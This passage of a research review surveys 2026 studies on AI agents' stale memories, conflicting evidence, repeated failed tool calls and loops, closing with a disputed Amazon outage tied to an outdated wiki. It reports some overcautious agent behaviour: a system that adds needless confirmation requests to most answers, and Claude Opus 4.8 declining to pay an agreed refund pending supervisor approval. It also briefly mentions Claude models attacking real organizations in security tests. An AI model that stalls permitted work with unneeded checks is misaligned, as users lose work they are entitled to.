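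On a separate set of cases where nothing had changed, the full system rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add requests for the user to confirm something. Reviewing models judged most of these requests unnecessary. A version that made only repairs rewrote 3% of the answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so Sun and He recommend it wherever needless questions would annoy users.

Xiong and colleagues also report later scores from their modified test, in which an agent rejoins a team after four others have changed the shared state. With a baseline called Static, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on propagated scenarios, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%. In the original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on these scenarios. The modified test may have suited Gemini, but it was clearly not easy for the other two models.

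### Documents that accumulate

STALE leaves the conflict unstated, but Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) made it obvious in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* and examined what models did next. In one of their six dialogues, a user first asks about the benefits of vitamin D, then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision. In the third turn, the user points out that the sources contradict each other and asks which are correct. In the fourth, the user asks what daily dose to take.

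Each turn adds five retrieved passages to the context, and earlier ones remain. The researchers inserted misleading text, such as a claim that the World Health Organization had confirmed a treatment's complete safety, into 30% of the documents. These statements were false from the start, so the study tests unreliable evidence rather than stale evidence. But as with stale evidence, the agent has to act sensibly after it notices a conflict.

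By the automatic measures, the models that noticed most often were not the safest:

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction (third turn) | Gave dangerous advice (fourth turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 18% |

Neither column is reliable. The software counted an acknowledgement when it found certain keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of those counted. Qwen2.5-3B, the small model used to judge danger, found nearly three times as much as people did, partly because it misclassified discussions of a risk as endorsements. Yu and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative diagnosis.

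The better evidence comes from two people who labelled 450 pairs of responses. For each of the four models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 percentage points depending on whether the model had acknowledged the contradiction. However, the labellers rated few answers as dangerous (15% for Qwen2.5-7B and 6% for Mistral-7B), which left little room for a difference to appear. The result is a good reason not to treat an acknowledgement as a sign of safety, but it doesn't prove that acknowledging a contradiction has no effect.

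The four instructions had mixed effects. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to express uncertainty when the evidence conflicted reduced human-rated danger from 15% to 8%. None of the instructions helped Llama-3-8B on the automatic measure, although all of them made it acknowledge the contradiction more often.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the problem gets worse as models get larger. Among responses that acknowledged a contradiction, people rated 33% as dangerous for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 91% for Qwen2.5-32B. These figures are based on very few cases. The figure for the 7B model, 54%, is also hard to reconcile with the 15% of its answers that people rated dangerous overall. And GPT-4o, tested without special instructions, gave dangerous advice in the fourth turn at most 0.5% of the time, even by an automatic measure that overestimates danger.

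Newer models still have trouble with conflicts that the available memories cannot settle. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on such conflicts. The models were better at spotting and explaining the conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking for clarification. Often a model described the conflict accurately and then made a recommendation without asking the one question whose answer would have changed it.

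## Memories that the agent keeps for itself

An agent that has worked with someone for months has a long history to consult. The harness can put all of it in the context, but this takes more compute with every conversation. Or the agent can work from a bounded memory, a short set of notes that it rewrites after each conversation. The harness then drops the conversation, so the agent later sees only the notes.

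An agent that keeps the full history has both Alice's old and new addresses in its text when it writes to her. If it keeps notes instead, it has to choose between the addresses when it rewrites the notes, before it knows what anyone will ask. If it fails to replace the old address, the notes will contain a stale address and nothing that corrects it.

### The cost of short notes

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) compared the two approaches on 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations with an assistant. Each question asks for the current value of a fact that changed between conversations. In the main test, the history contained only the relevant conversations, about two per question, and the notes were limited to 300 characters, roughly 50 words.

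| Model | Correct, full history | Correct, own notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only when it had the full history and one only when it had its notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0033).

Patel concludes that agents have trouble maintaining facts that change, but the test has no questions about facts that stayed the same, so it cannot distinguish trouble with updates from ordinary forgetting. Some of the errors look like forgetting, so the 15-point drop does not measure how often agents gave stale answers. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about Rachel, whereas an agent with an outdated note would have named her previous home.

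Patel tested whether the 300-character limit was too small by running GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions with a history 24 times as long, about 48 conversations. Accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit in proportion, to about 7,150 characters, changed the wording of every answer but left accuracy at 28%, because four answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

The test had so few questions that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer notes. The added conversations also contained no further changes to the facts in question, so the agent had more to sort through but no more updates to make. Patel reports no full-history score at this length, so it is unclear how much of the fall is specific to notes.

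### Stronger models keep better notes

Patel argues that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closes the gap. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt the claim about larger models. Its benchmark, AgingBench, takes an agent through 50 conversations totaling about 122,000 tokens. Some facts about the user change repeatedly, while similar facts about other people accumulate. In one design, the agent keeps a notebook and adds, rewrites and deletes notes after each conversation. The prompt calls for short notes but sets no limit on the notebook's total length.

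| Model | Outdated answers, changed facts (notebook) | Correct, unchanged facts (notebook) | Correct, unchanged facts (full history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 19% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6% | 87% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 92% | 97% |

With the two newer models, the notebook did almost as well as the full history. GPT-4o-mini's notebook failed in ways that had little to do with updates. One user mentioned being loyal to VelvetEssence, a cosmetics brand, and the model recorded it as a preferred store. When the user later asked about cosmetics, the model named a neighbour's brand. After the 24th conversation, a single notebook update deleted 86 notes and left five.

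A tight limit on memory length caused even a strong model to lose facts. In another design, the agent keeps the latest conversation in full and compresses everything older into a summary about 2% as long. With GPT-6 Luna, the agent gave outdated answers for only 4% of the facts that changed, but by the end its memory had lost 97% of the facts that never changed. The 300-character limit may therefore explain much of what Patel measured for GPT-5.4.

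Commercial systems also have trouble with updates. Patel cites OpenAI's own evaluation of ChatGPT's memory, in which the system updated outdated context 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test.

### Training a model to keep current values

Patel also built an environment for training agents on this task. It scores an agent's final answer like this:

reward = c + λs

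Here c is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, s is −1 if the answer asserts a replaced value and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Patel's one reported training run used only c, so it does not show whether penalizing stale answers helps.

The run trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a method in which a model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The tasks used generated sequences of six to eight short conversations. In one, the user settles in Chicago, later moves to Atlanta, and then talks about a desk, the weather and a recipe. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped at step 175 because nearly every attempt succeeded, leaving no better ones to reinforce.

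After training, the model answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly (16.7%), up from 7 (9.0%). The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the model still answered all seven of the questions it got right before training, which Patel does not report. The result suggests that practice on simple invented conversations can carry over to real ones, but the trained model still failed five out of six questions.

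### When the agent has to act on a memory

Asking an agent questions about what it remembers does not show whether it will use a fact when it acts. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this with tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical customer-support case, the agent and a customer agree on a partial refund, revise the amount in a later session, and settle the refund in a final session where nobody repeats the figure. The agent succeeds only if its tool calls make the right change in a database. Software checks beforehand that the final session does not reveal the value. In the pilot study, agents without memory never succeeded on such tasks.

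The study compares five memory designs with having no memory, over 23,440 episodes (an episode is one session). These are the results for updated facts with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Design | What the agent reads | Success, range over models and domains |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | All earlier sessions | 100% |
| Rolling summary | A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
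| Fact store | A list in which new values overwrite old ones | 70–100% |
| Retrieval | Earlier text closest in meaning to the task | 30–95% |

The fifth design is a hybrid that combines the fact store with retrieval. In the pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on 50% to 80% of these tasks, depending on the domain, while the fact store alone succeeded on 75% to 100%. Retrieval brought back the old values that the fact store had overwritten.

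The rolling summary did far better here than Patel's notes. One likely reason is that these histories are only four to six sessions long, so there is much less to leave out.

The agent often did not act on the latest value even when it retrieved it. In the pilot, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. The remaining 45% is an upper bound on how often the agent ignored the value. A person who checked 100 episodes from the study found seven in which the software had missed the agent's use of a remembered value, usually because the value was in a different format. In the other 25 pilot episodes, the agent sometimes asked the user or averaged the two values instead of acting on the old one.

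Newer models still have the problem. On customer-support tasks where facts had been updated, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 75% of the time with retrieval and every time with the summary or the fact store.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. It completed only 75% of these tasks, even with every earlier session in its context. It quoted the remembered refund but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the record could be traced only to its own messages repeating what the user had said. This counts as a failure in the test, but a company might want an agent that handles refunds to behave this way. The trial was small, with 50 episodes per design.

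### Adding stale records on purpose

Mishra and Mishra also mixed false or outdated records into the customer-support memories. Stale records harmed the hybrid most, lowering its success rate by 25 percentage points when 30% of the memory was stale. The fact store lost up to 20 points. The study's success rates move in steps of five points, which implies that each setting had about 20 tasks that depended on memory, so a loss of 25 points is about five tasks.

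A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so the researchers used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The only harm that remained significant was the one to the hybrid (p = 0.030). The fact store's loss had looked significant before the correction (p = 0.013) but not after. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be chance. On the easiest tasks, the advantage of having some memory over none remained significant for every design and domain.

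### When an old memory is worse than none

In those tests, a flawed memory still usually beat having none. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, show how it can do worse. Their simulated agent has to choose the right tool for each task and remembers which tools have worked. At some point the accepted tool changes without any announcement, and the agent can learn of this only from its own results. These are the success rates during the 40 tasks of a full reversal, averaged over 50 runs:

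| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only (every record stays in use) | 21.0% |
| Overwriting, after successes only | 21.0% |
| Clearing the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA (retires contradicted records) | 95.0% |

Overwriting did not help because this version saves only successful experiences. An agent that keeps choosing the old tool never produces a success that would replace the old record.

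According to Zhou and colleagues, append-only memory is worse than no memory when ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that retrieval returns a stale record, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of any current records that retrieval also returns.

TEPA files each record under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the results that support it (s) and contradict it (f). It estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

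(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retires the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A record with ten successes would need 25 contradictions to fail that test, so a second test looks only at recent results and retires a record when fewer than 34% of at least three were successes. Retired records stay in an archive, where people can inspect them, but retrieval no longer returns them. The remaining errors, about two per run, came mostly right after the reversal.

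Scripted programs, rather than language models, made the choices in this experiment and in a repetition with real files and tools, which gave nearly the same figures. The 21% therefore shows what can happen to an agent that follows its records faithfully, but the experiment didn't measure how often a language model would do so. In another scripted test, on changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tries out new records did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

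The evidence from a real model is more modest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the shorter FactConsolidation list, TEPA reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. Simply overwriting old values did equally well, because this list states each new value outright. On the longest list, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of selecting the right statements from a very long record, which retiring old statements does not solve.

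### Writing, retrieval and use

An agent can lose or ignore a current fact at three stages. When writing to memory, the system may omit the fact, garble it, or fail to retire the version it replaces. During retrieval, the search may fail to return the stored fact. During use, the model may act on something else even though the fact is in its context.

*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that a system can make two opposite errors when it writes facts to memory, such as the time of a meeting. If it doesn't recognize that 10:45 replaces 9:30, both times remain active. If it confuses two meetings, the new time of one can displace the correct time of the other. When the researchers made the system miss 20% of updates, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when it handled no updates. When they made it merge facts wrongly at the same rate,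 22.5% of queries lost their current value. Making the rule for matching facts stricter or looser may therefore only replace one error with the other.

To find the stage responsible for an error, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. Accuracy is A₁ with the system as built, A₂ when a perfect search returns everything relevant from the system's own store, and A₃ when the model receives the relevant passages of the original conversations. Then:

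- retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- writing error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

In one case, the user's budget app works with ZephyrBank and Alex's finance app works with StarlingBank. When asked about the user's app, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. A perfect search corrected three of them. The other three had lost the connection between the user's app and ZephyrBank when they saved their memories, so only the original passages helped. This error involves another person's data rather than an old value, but the same method works for both.

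Studies disagree about which stage loses the most facts. *SAGE* (2026) traces 36 of its system's 39 errors on updated facts to the stage between storage and the model's context. *Eywa* (2026) reports 59 remaining errors on questions of all kinds. Retrieval or the selection that followed dropped the fact in 39 of them, the system had never extracted it in 12, and the model failed to use it in only one.

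Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested 13 memory configurations and reached the opposite conclusion, that the main weakness is in how systems use evidence. When a system failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing. However, they judged whether evidence was retrievable by running a separate search over the original conversations. The failed system may never have stored a fact that this search can find, or may never have retrieved it into its context, so some of these failures probably occurred in writing to memory or in retrieval.

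The line between retrieval and use is also less clear than the three stages suggest. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two memories on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Both memories returned the same statement first for every question, and it was almost always the current one. One memory also returned older versions below it, while the other had deleted them. Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the older versions and 98.3% without them, and GLM-4.6 answered 68.4% and 97.9%. A measure that checks only the top result rates the two memories as equal. The added errors could be classed as failures of use, because the model usually had the current fact, or as failures of retrieval, because the memory returned outdated facts with it.

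Adding the year to each statement raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy with the older versions to 98.3% as well. This is an easy fix, but it needs a memory store that keeps reliable dates. Murshed found that Mem0, a widely used memory system, returned no date showing when a memory was valid. Graphiti, another such system, marked most outdated entries correctly when writing, but its default search did not use the marks. Putting the valid entries first raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3% on a sample of 150 facts.

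A better model helps only at the stages it carries out. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna cut outdated answers from 50% to 6% when the model wrote its own notebook. With ordinary retrieval, where the model only searches and reads the raw conversations, outdated answers fell from 57% to 54%.

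## Failed actions left in the record

Besides notes from earlier sessions, an agent reads a log of its actions in the current session, including those that failed. The entry for a failed call accurately records that the agent made the call and that it failed, but it also contains a value the agent shouldn't use again. Liao and colleagues' audit therefore counts such entries as competing statements.

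Suppose an agent looks up a colleague with `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the tool is called `find_contact`. Most harnesses copy the failed call into the context word for word, add the error message and ask the model to continue. The pattern goes back to ReAct, a 2022 design in which a model alternates between actions and observations. It is sensible because the error message comes from the software that ran the call, so it is reliable, and a model that reads it should be less likely to repeat the call.

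*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this expectation on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In all six, the record of the failure made the model more likely to repeat the failed call.

### Corrective gain

The tests used a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Three of the models also did program repair, where an action is a whole Python function and the interpreter reports what went wrong.

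Gumaan did not wait for the models to make mistakes. A program took correct calls and broke each one in a fixed way, for example by misspelling the tool's name, leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. All the models therefore faced failed calls from the same pool. The study then compared the probability of the failed call before and after the harness recorded it:

G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the failed call and its error message)

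Gumaan calls G the corrective gain. G is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely, which is the effect the harness is designed to have. Unlike the audit's score, G uses log-probabilities, summed over the tokens of the call.

In the simulated office, the average gain was −17.4, or −1.03 per token. With natural logarithms, that makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average. The average gain per token was about the same in program repair, although the functions were several times as long as the tool calls.

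A call can become far more likely and still be improbable, so Gumaan calculated the failed call's share of the combined probability of four candidates (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones). On average, this share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The last column below shows how often the model would have written exactly the failed call if it always chose the most probable token. Before the attempt, this figure was zero for every model.

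| Model | Gain per token | Share of four candidates, before | Share of four candidates, after | Would write the failed call again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

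The last column averages 19%, but nearly all of that comes from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest change per token but never repeated the call. As in the audit, a large shift in probability often leaves the action unchanged.

### Copying and meaning

Recording a failed call adds both the text of the call and the fact that it failed to the model's context. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so the text alone might make the model more likely to repeat the call, regardless of the error message.

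To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", which doesn't indicate whether the call worked:

copying part = log P(failed call | context with the call and a neutral reply) − log P(failed call | context before the attempt)

meaning part = log P(failed call | context with the call and its error message) − log P(failed call | context with the call and a neutral reply)

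The copying part and the meaning part add up to −G. For SmolLM2-1.7B, they were 11.67 and 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the total.

The meaning part would be negative if the error message discouraged repetition. In the simulated office it was slightly positive, possibly because the message names the tool and the argument again. In program repair it was slightly negative, so the interpreter's output made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. The copying part was far larger. For SmolLM2-360M, it was 71.0, compared with −0.7 for the meaning part.

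Further tests on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B support this account. Neither shortening the error message nor expanding it to name the correct argument made a measurable difference. But quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python does with faulty lines, raised the call's log-probability by another 0.7. Letting the same call fail twice raised it by 3.3. When the log showed a different wrong call failing instead, the original call's log-probability was 13.7 lower than with the standard record.

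The correct call usually shares most of its words with the failed one, so copying should favour it too. Its log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average, and the gap between the two calls still moved 13.1 in favour of the failed one.

### What the harness could write instead

If the wording of the failed call causes the harm, the harness can remove the call and keep the diagnosis. Gumaan replaced the call with a short description, such as a note that the first attempt to use `find_contact` failed because an argument had the wrong name. This removed 76% of the effect across the six models. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well on the two models tested with it, so the benefit came from removing the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by only 0.07, in the wrong direction.

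Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 office tasks by itself, with up to six steps each. The model always chose the most probable token. A run counted as a loop if it used all six steps and repeated an action.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
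| Keeps both and adds "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describes the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deletes the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, only blocking and deleting changed repetition by clearly more than chance would explain. The instruction had no reliable effect on repetition, yet the agent solved 14 tasks with it instead of 10. Gumaan does not explain this gain.

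Describing the failure and blocking repeats did not help the agent solve more tasks, partly because 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, when the harness needed a call. Blocking can also lead the agent to change a failed call without fixing it. In one task, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file, and its call failed. When the harness blocked that call, the agent kept retrying it with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

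### Why deleting the attempt backfired

Deleting the failed call leaves the model nothing to copy, but it also restores the exact context that produced the call. A model that always chooses the most probable token will then write the same call again, and the harness will delete that one too. In the file-saving task, the agent converted the distance correctly and then made the same failing call five times.

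Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change should not consist of adding the failed call. This advice applies most strictly to models that always choose the most probable token, since random sampling could produce a different call from the same context.

The deletion result also limits what we can conclude from the corrective gain. In the probability tests, a program wrote the failed calls, and none of them would have been any model's first choice before the attempt, so they had a lot of room to become more likely. When an agent runs freely, it has just chosen the call that failed, so that call was already very likely. In that situation, even this very small model repeated failed calls far less often with the standard record than with the attempt deleted (31% against 80%), although copying works against the error message.

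### The same question for larger models

In Gumaan's three SmolLM2 models, the effect seems to shrink with size, since the total gain went from −23.9 for the smallest to −13.9 for the largest. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects the 38 billion figure as a prediction.

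*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from larger models on a related problem. It defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result, whether or not the earlier call failed. In one example, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times and gets the same coordinates each time, because it does not mark that server as visited until later.

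The researchers took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped and rebuilt the context with different versions of the record. They then sampled the next action 16 times from each:

| Record of the earlier call | Model repeats the call |
|---|---|
| Original call and result | 15.3% |
| One-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| Deleted | 43.3% |

The researchers also fixed 300 decision points before running the model, because choosing points where it had looped could have distorted the comparison. At these 300 points, the model repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. In the test of 150 points, the model chose its tokens partly at random, so the harm from deleting a record doesn't depend on always choosing the most probable token.

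These results agree with Gumaan's free-running test on deletion. They provide less evidence about copying, because the one-line statement still names the call and a useful search result differs from an error message.

Keeping the full record reduces loops but does not prevent them. On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. When the harness summarized all but the latest messages each time the history exceeded about 4,000 tokens, it looped in 57.3%. Some of the added loops involved calls that the summary had replaced. But in 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Adding a list of past actions to the summary did not reduce looping (62.7% of runs).

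Stronger models loop as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of CodeGym tasks with its full history and in 34.3% with summaries. With summaries, it failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. Hard tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so loops may explain only part of that gap.

### Training agents to leave loops

DeLoop is also the name of Chen and colleagues' training method, which turns an agent's own loops into examples:

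1. Software searches the agent's past runs for loops. Each looping call becomes the rejected action.
2. The first later action in the same run that is different and not itself a loop becomes the preferred action.
3. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, given the context just before the loop.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for training on pairs of outputs. The software doesn't require information about whether the agent completed the task. For Qwen3-8B, 83% of the training pairs came from runs that failed.

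| Model | Runs with a loop, before | Runs with a loop, after | Tasks solved, before | Tasks solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Training mainly helped Qwen3-8B finish tasks in fewer steps, an average of 4.7 instead of 15.0, with almost the same success rate. It mostly taught the model to avoid the repeated call, and much less what to do instead. The log-probability of looping calls fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred actions also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

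Answering early did not reduce accuracy. On 164 tasks that the trained model finished within four steps on average, it was correct 30.1% of the time, the same as the untrained model, which took 13 steps. The two larger models made better use of the steps they saved and solved about seven percentage points more tasks.

A simpler control is to have software refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result. This stops most of the wasted tool use, but Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%). After training, it tried in 13.6% of tasks.

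Training helped less in some other settings. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on a wider mix of tasks still looped in 83.5% of runs on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, down from 96.5% before training. The share of tasks it solved fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

### Failures without an error message

Some actions fail without producing an error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to message several employees of a simulated company about invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson. The click fails and Mike's chat stays on the screen, but the agent assumes it has switched chats and sends Mark's message to Mike.

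MIRAGE-Bench freezes such a run just before the critical decision, asks a model for the next action and has a second model judge whether that action fits the context. One of its six categories covers logs with repeated or failed actions, where the agent should notice the problem and try something else. The researchers found that even the strongest models they tested acted against their context, and that open models were closer to commercial ones than expected. These findings cover the whole benchmark, so they do not show how often models repeat failed actions.

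A web search can also fail without an error message, by returning only irrelevant pages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested whether models are less likely to abandon such a search when it appears to be their own. Their benchmark, IBIS, contains 245 cases in which three people agreed that the search results were clearly irrelevant, so the agent should search again. In another 209 cases, at least one result was worth opening.

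Each model received every case in two versions. In one, the log showed the model itself calling the search tool. In the other, the same results appeared as outside reference material.

| Model | Searches again when it should: own search | Searches again when it should: outside material | Opens a page when it should: own search | Opens a page when it should: outside material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
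| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.1% | 41.2% | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% | 100% | 91.9% |

Each of the six models rejected irrelevant results less often when the log attributed the search to that model. Zhang and colleagues call this inertia bias, a loss of objectivity about one's own actions. None of the 18 surface features they checked, such as the number and length of the search results, could predict which cases a model would answer differently in the two versions.

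This check does not rule out a simpler explanation. In the outside-material version, the log contains no search, so a model may run one just because searching is the usual first step. The right-hand columns fit this explanation, since all six models also opened useful pages less often in that version. The scoring counts any call to the search tool as a new search, so a model that sent the same query again would pass.

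The tendency to search first is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the models gained more on irrelevant results than they lost on useful ones. GPT-4.1's average over the two kinds of case rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. But the experiment does not cleanly measure models' attachment to their own work, because Qwen3-Max wrote the benchmark's queries and the other five models had not written the searches that the log attributed to them. The experiment changed how the context described the source of the search, much as the audit's experiment with source labels did.

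To fix this, the researchers have the model judge the results in a separate context that contains only the task, the query and the results. GPT-4.1 then rejected irrelevant results 86.9% of the time and still opened useful pages 96.2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected irrelevant results 75.5% of the time, better than with its own log but worse than with outside material. In a full research agent using GPT-4o, adding this filter raised accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from 59.4% to 61.8%, or four more correct answers out of 165.

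### Clearing the history after a wrong turn

*MOON* (2026) shows that deleting the record can also help navigation agents. These agents follow written directions through simulated buildings, using camera images and a history of what they have seen. In tests of four existing agents, the researchers stopped a run when the agent had strayed more than two metres from the route, then continued it twice from the same spot, once with the history and once without. They made the same comparison for agents still on the route.

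| Where the agent is | Success with history | Success with history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Has just left the route (915 cases) | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Still on the route (1,465 cases) | 76.0% | 48.3% |

Clearing the history doubled agents' success after a wrong turn but seriously hurt their performance while they were still on the route. Agents that had just left the route and taken a step forward kept going without turning in 48.1% of cases with their history and 10.9% after it was cleared. A program that knew the shortest path did so in 1.9% of cases.

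Removing only the misleading images recorded since the wrong turn helped little. At least ten steps after the agents left the route, success was 13.1% with the full history, 16.3% without those images and 26.3% with no history. Filling the history with copies of the current image or with noise still caused more than half of the harm. This differs from Gumaan's result, where the exact words of the failed call mattered. The researchers suggest that the agents learned from expert demonstrations to associate a long history with being on the right route.

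Deletion probably works here because a wrong turn changes what the agent sees. After the history is deleted, the agent still has a new image from a new position, so its context differs from the one that led to the mistake. In Gumaan's office, a rejected call changed nothing, so deleting it restored the context that had led the agent to make the call.

Because clearing hurts agents that are on the route, the harness has to know when to do it. *MOON* adds a small trained judge that estimates from the directions, images and recent actions whether the agent is lost. When the judge raises an alarm, the system clears the history and a separately trained recovery module takes over. On a standard test with 1,839 routes, this raised success from 63.8% to 69.0%:

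| When the history is cleared | Success, clearing only | Success, with recovery module |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.2% | 60.4% |
| When the judge raises an alarm | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| When the agent has actually left the route | 69.0% | 71.2% |

The judge raised an alarm in 56.3% of the runs that would have failed and in 13.0% of those that would have succeeded. When the recovery module took over at the alarm but kept the old history, the success rate was 67.4%, not significantly below 69.0%. An agent trained to recover can apparently cope with most of the history that misleads an untrained one.

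## Incidents in which real systems were affected

In the experiments so far, a wrong action harmed nobody, but two cases from 2026 involved real systems. An engineer at Amazon followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page, and Claude models attacked real organizations during security tests.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a single week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. An early version of an internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted that line before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

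Amazon disputes much of this, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI. It blames user error, and its own systems for letting the error have a wider effect than it should have.

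The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement covers about a week of outages and the deleted line covered months. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader term than AI-written code, and could include a change that an engineer made on an AI tool's advice. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the outages to AI-assisted code and lists Amazon's cloud service among the affected systems, but Amazon denies both claims.

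If Amazon's account is right, stale evidence passed through an AI tool and affected a live system. A person carried out the action, so the incident doesn't show how an agent chooses its own action from a mixed context. It does show that having a person in between doesn't always prevent this kind of failure. Amazon does not say whether the tool told the engineer which page the advice came from or how old the page was.

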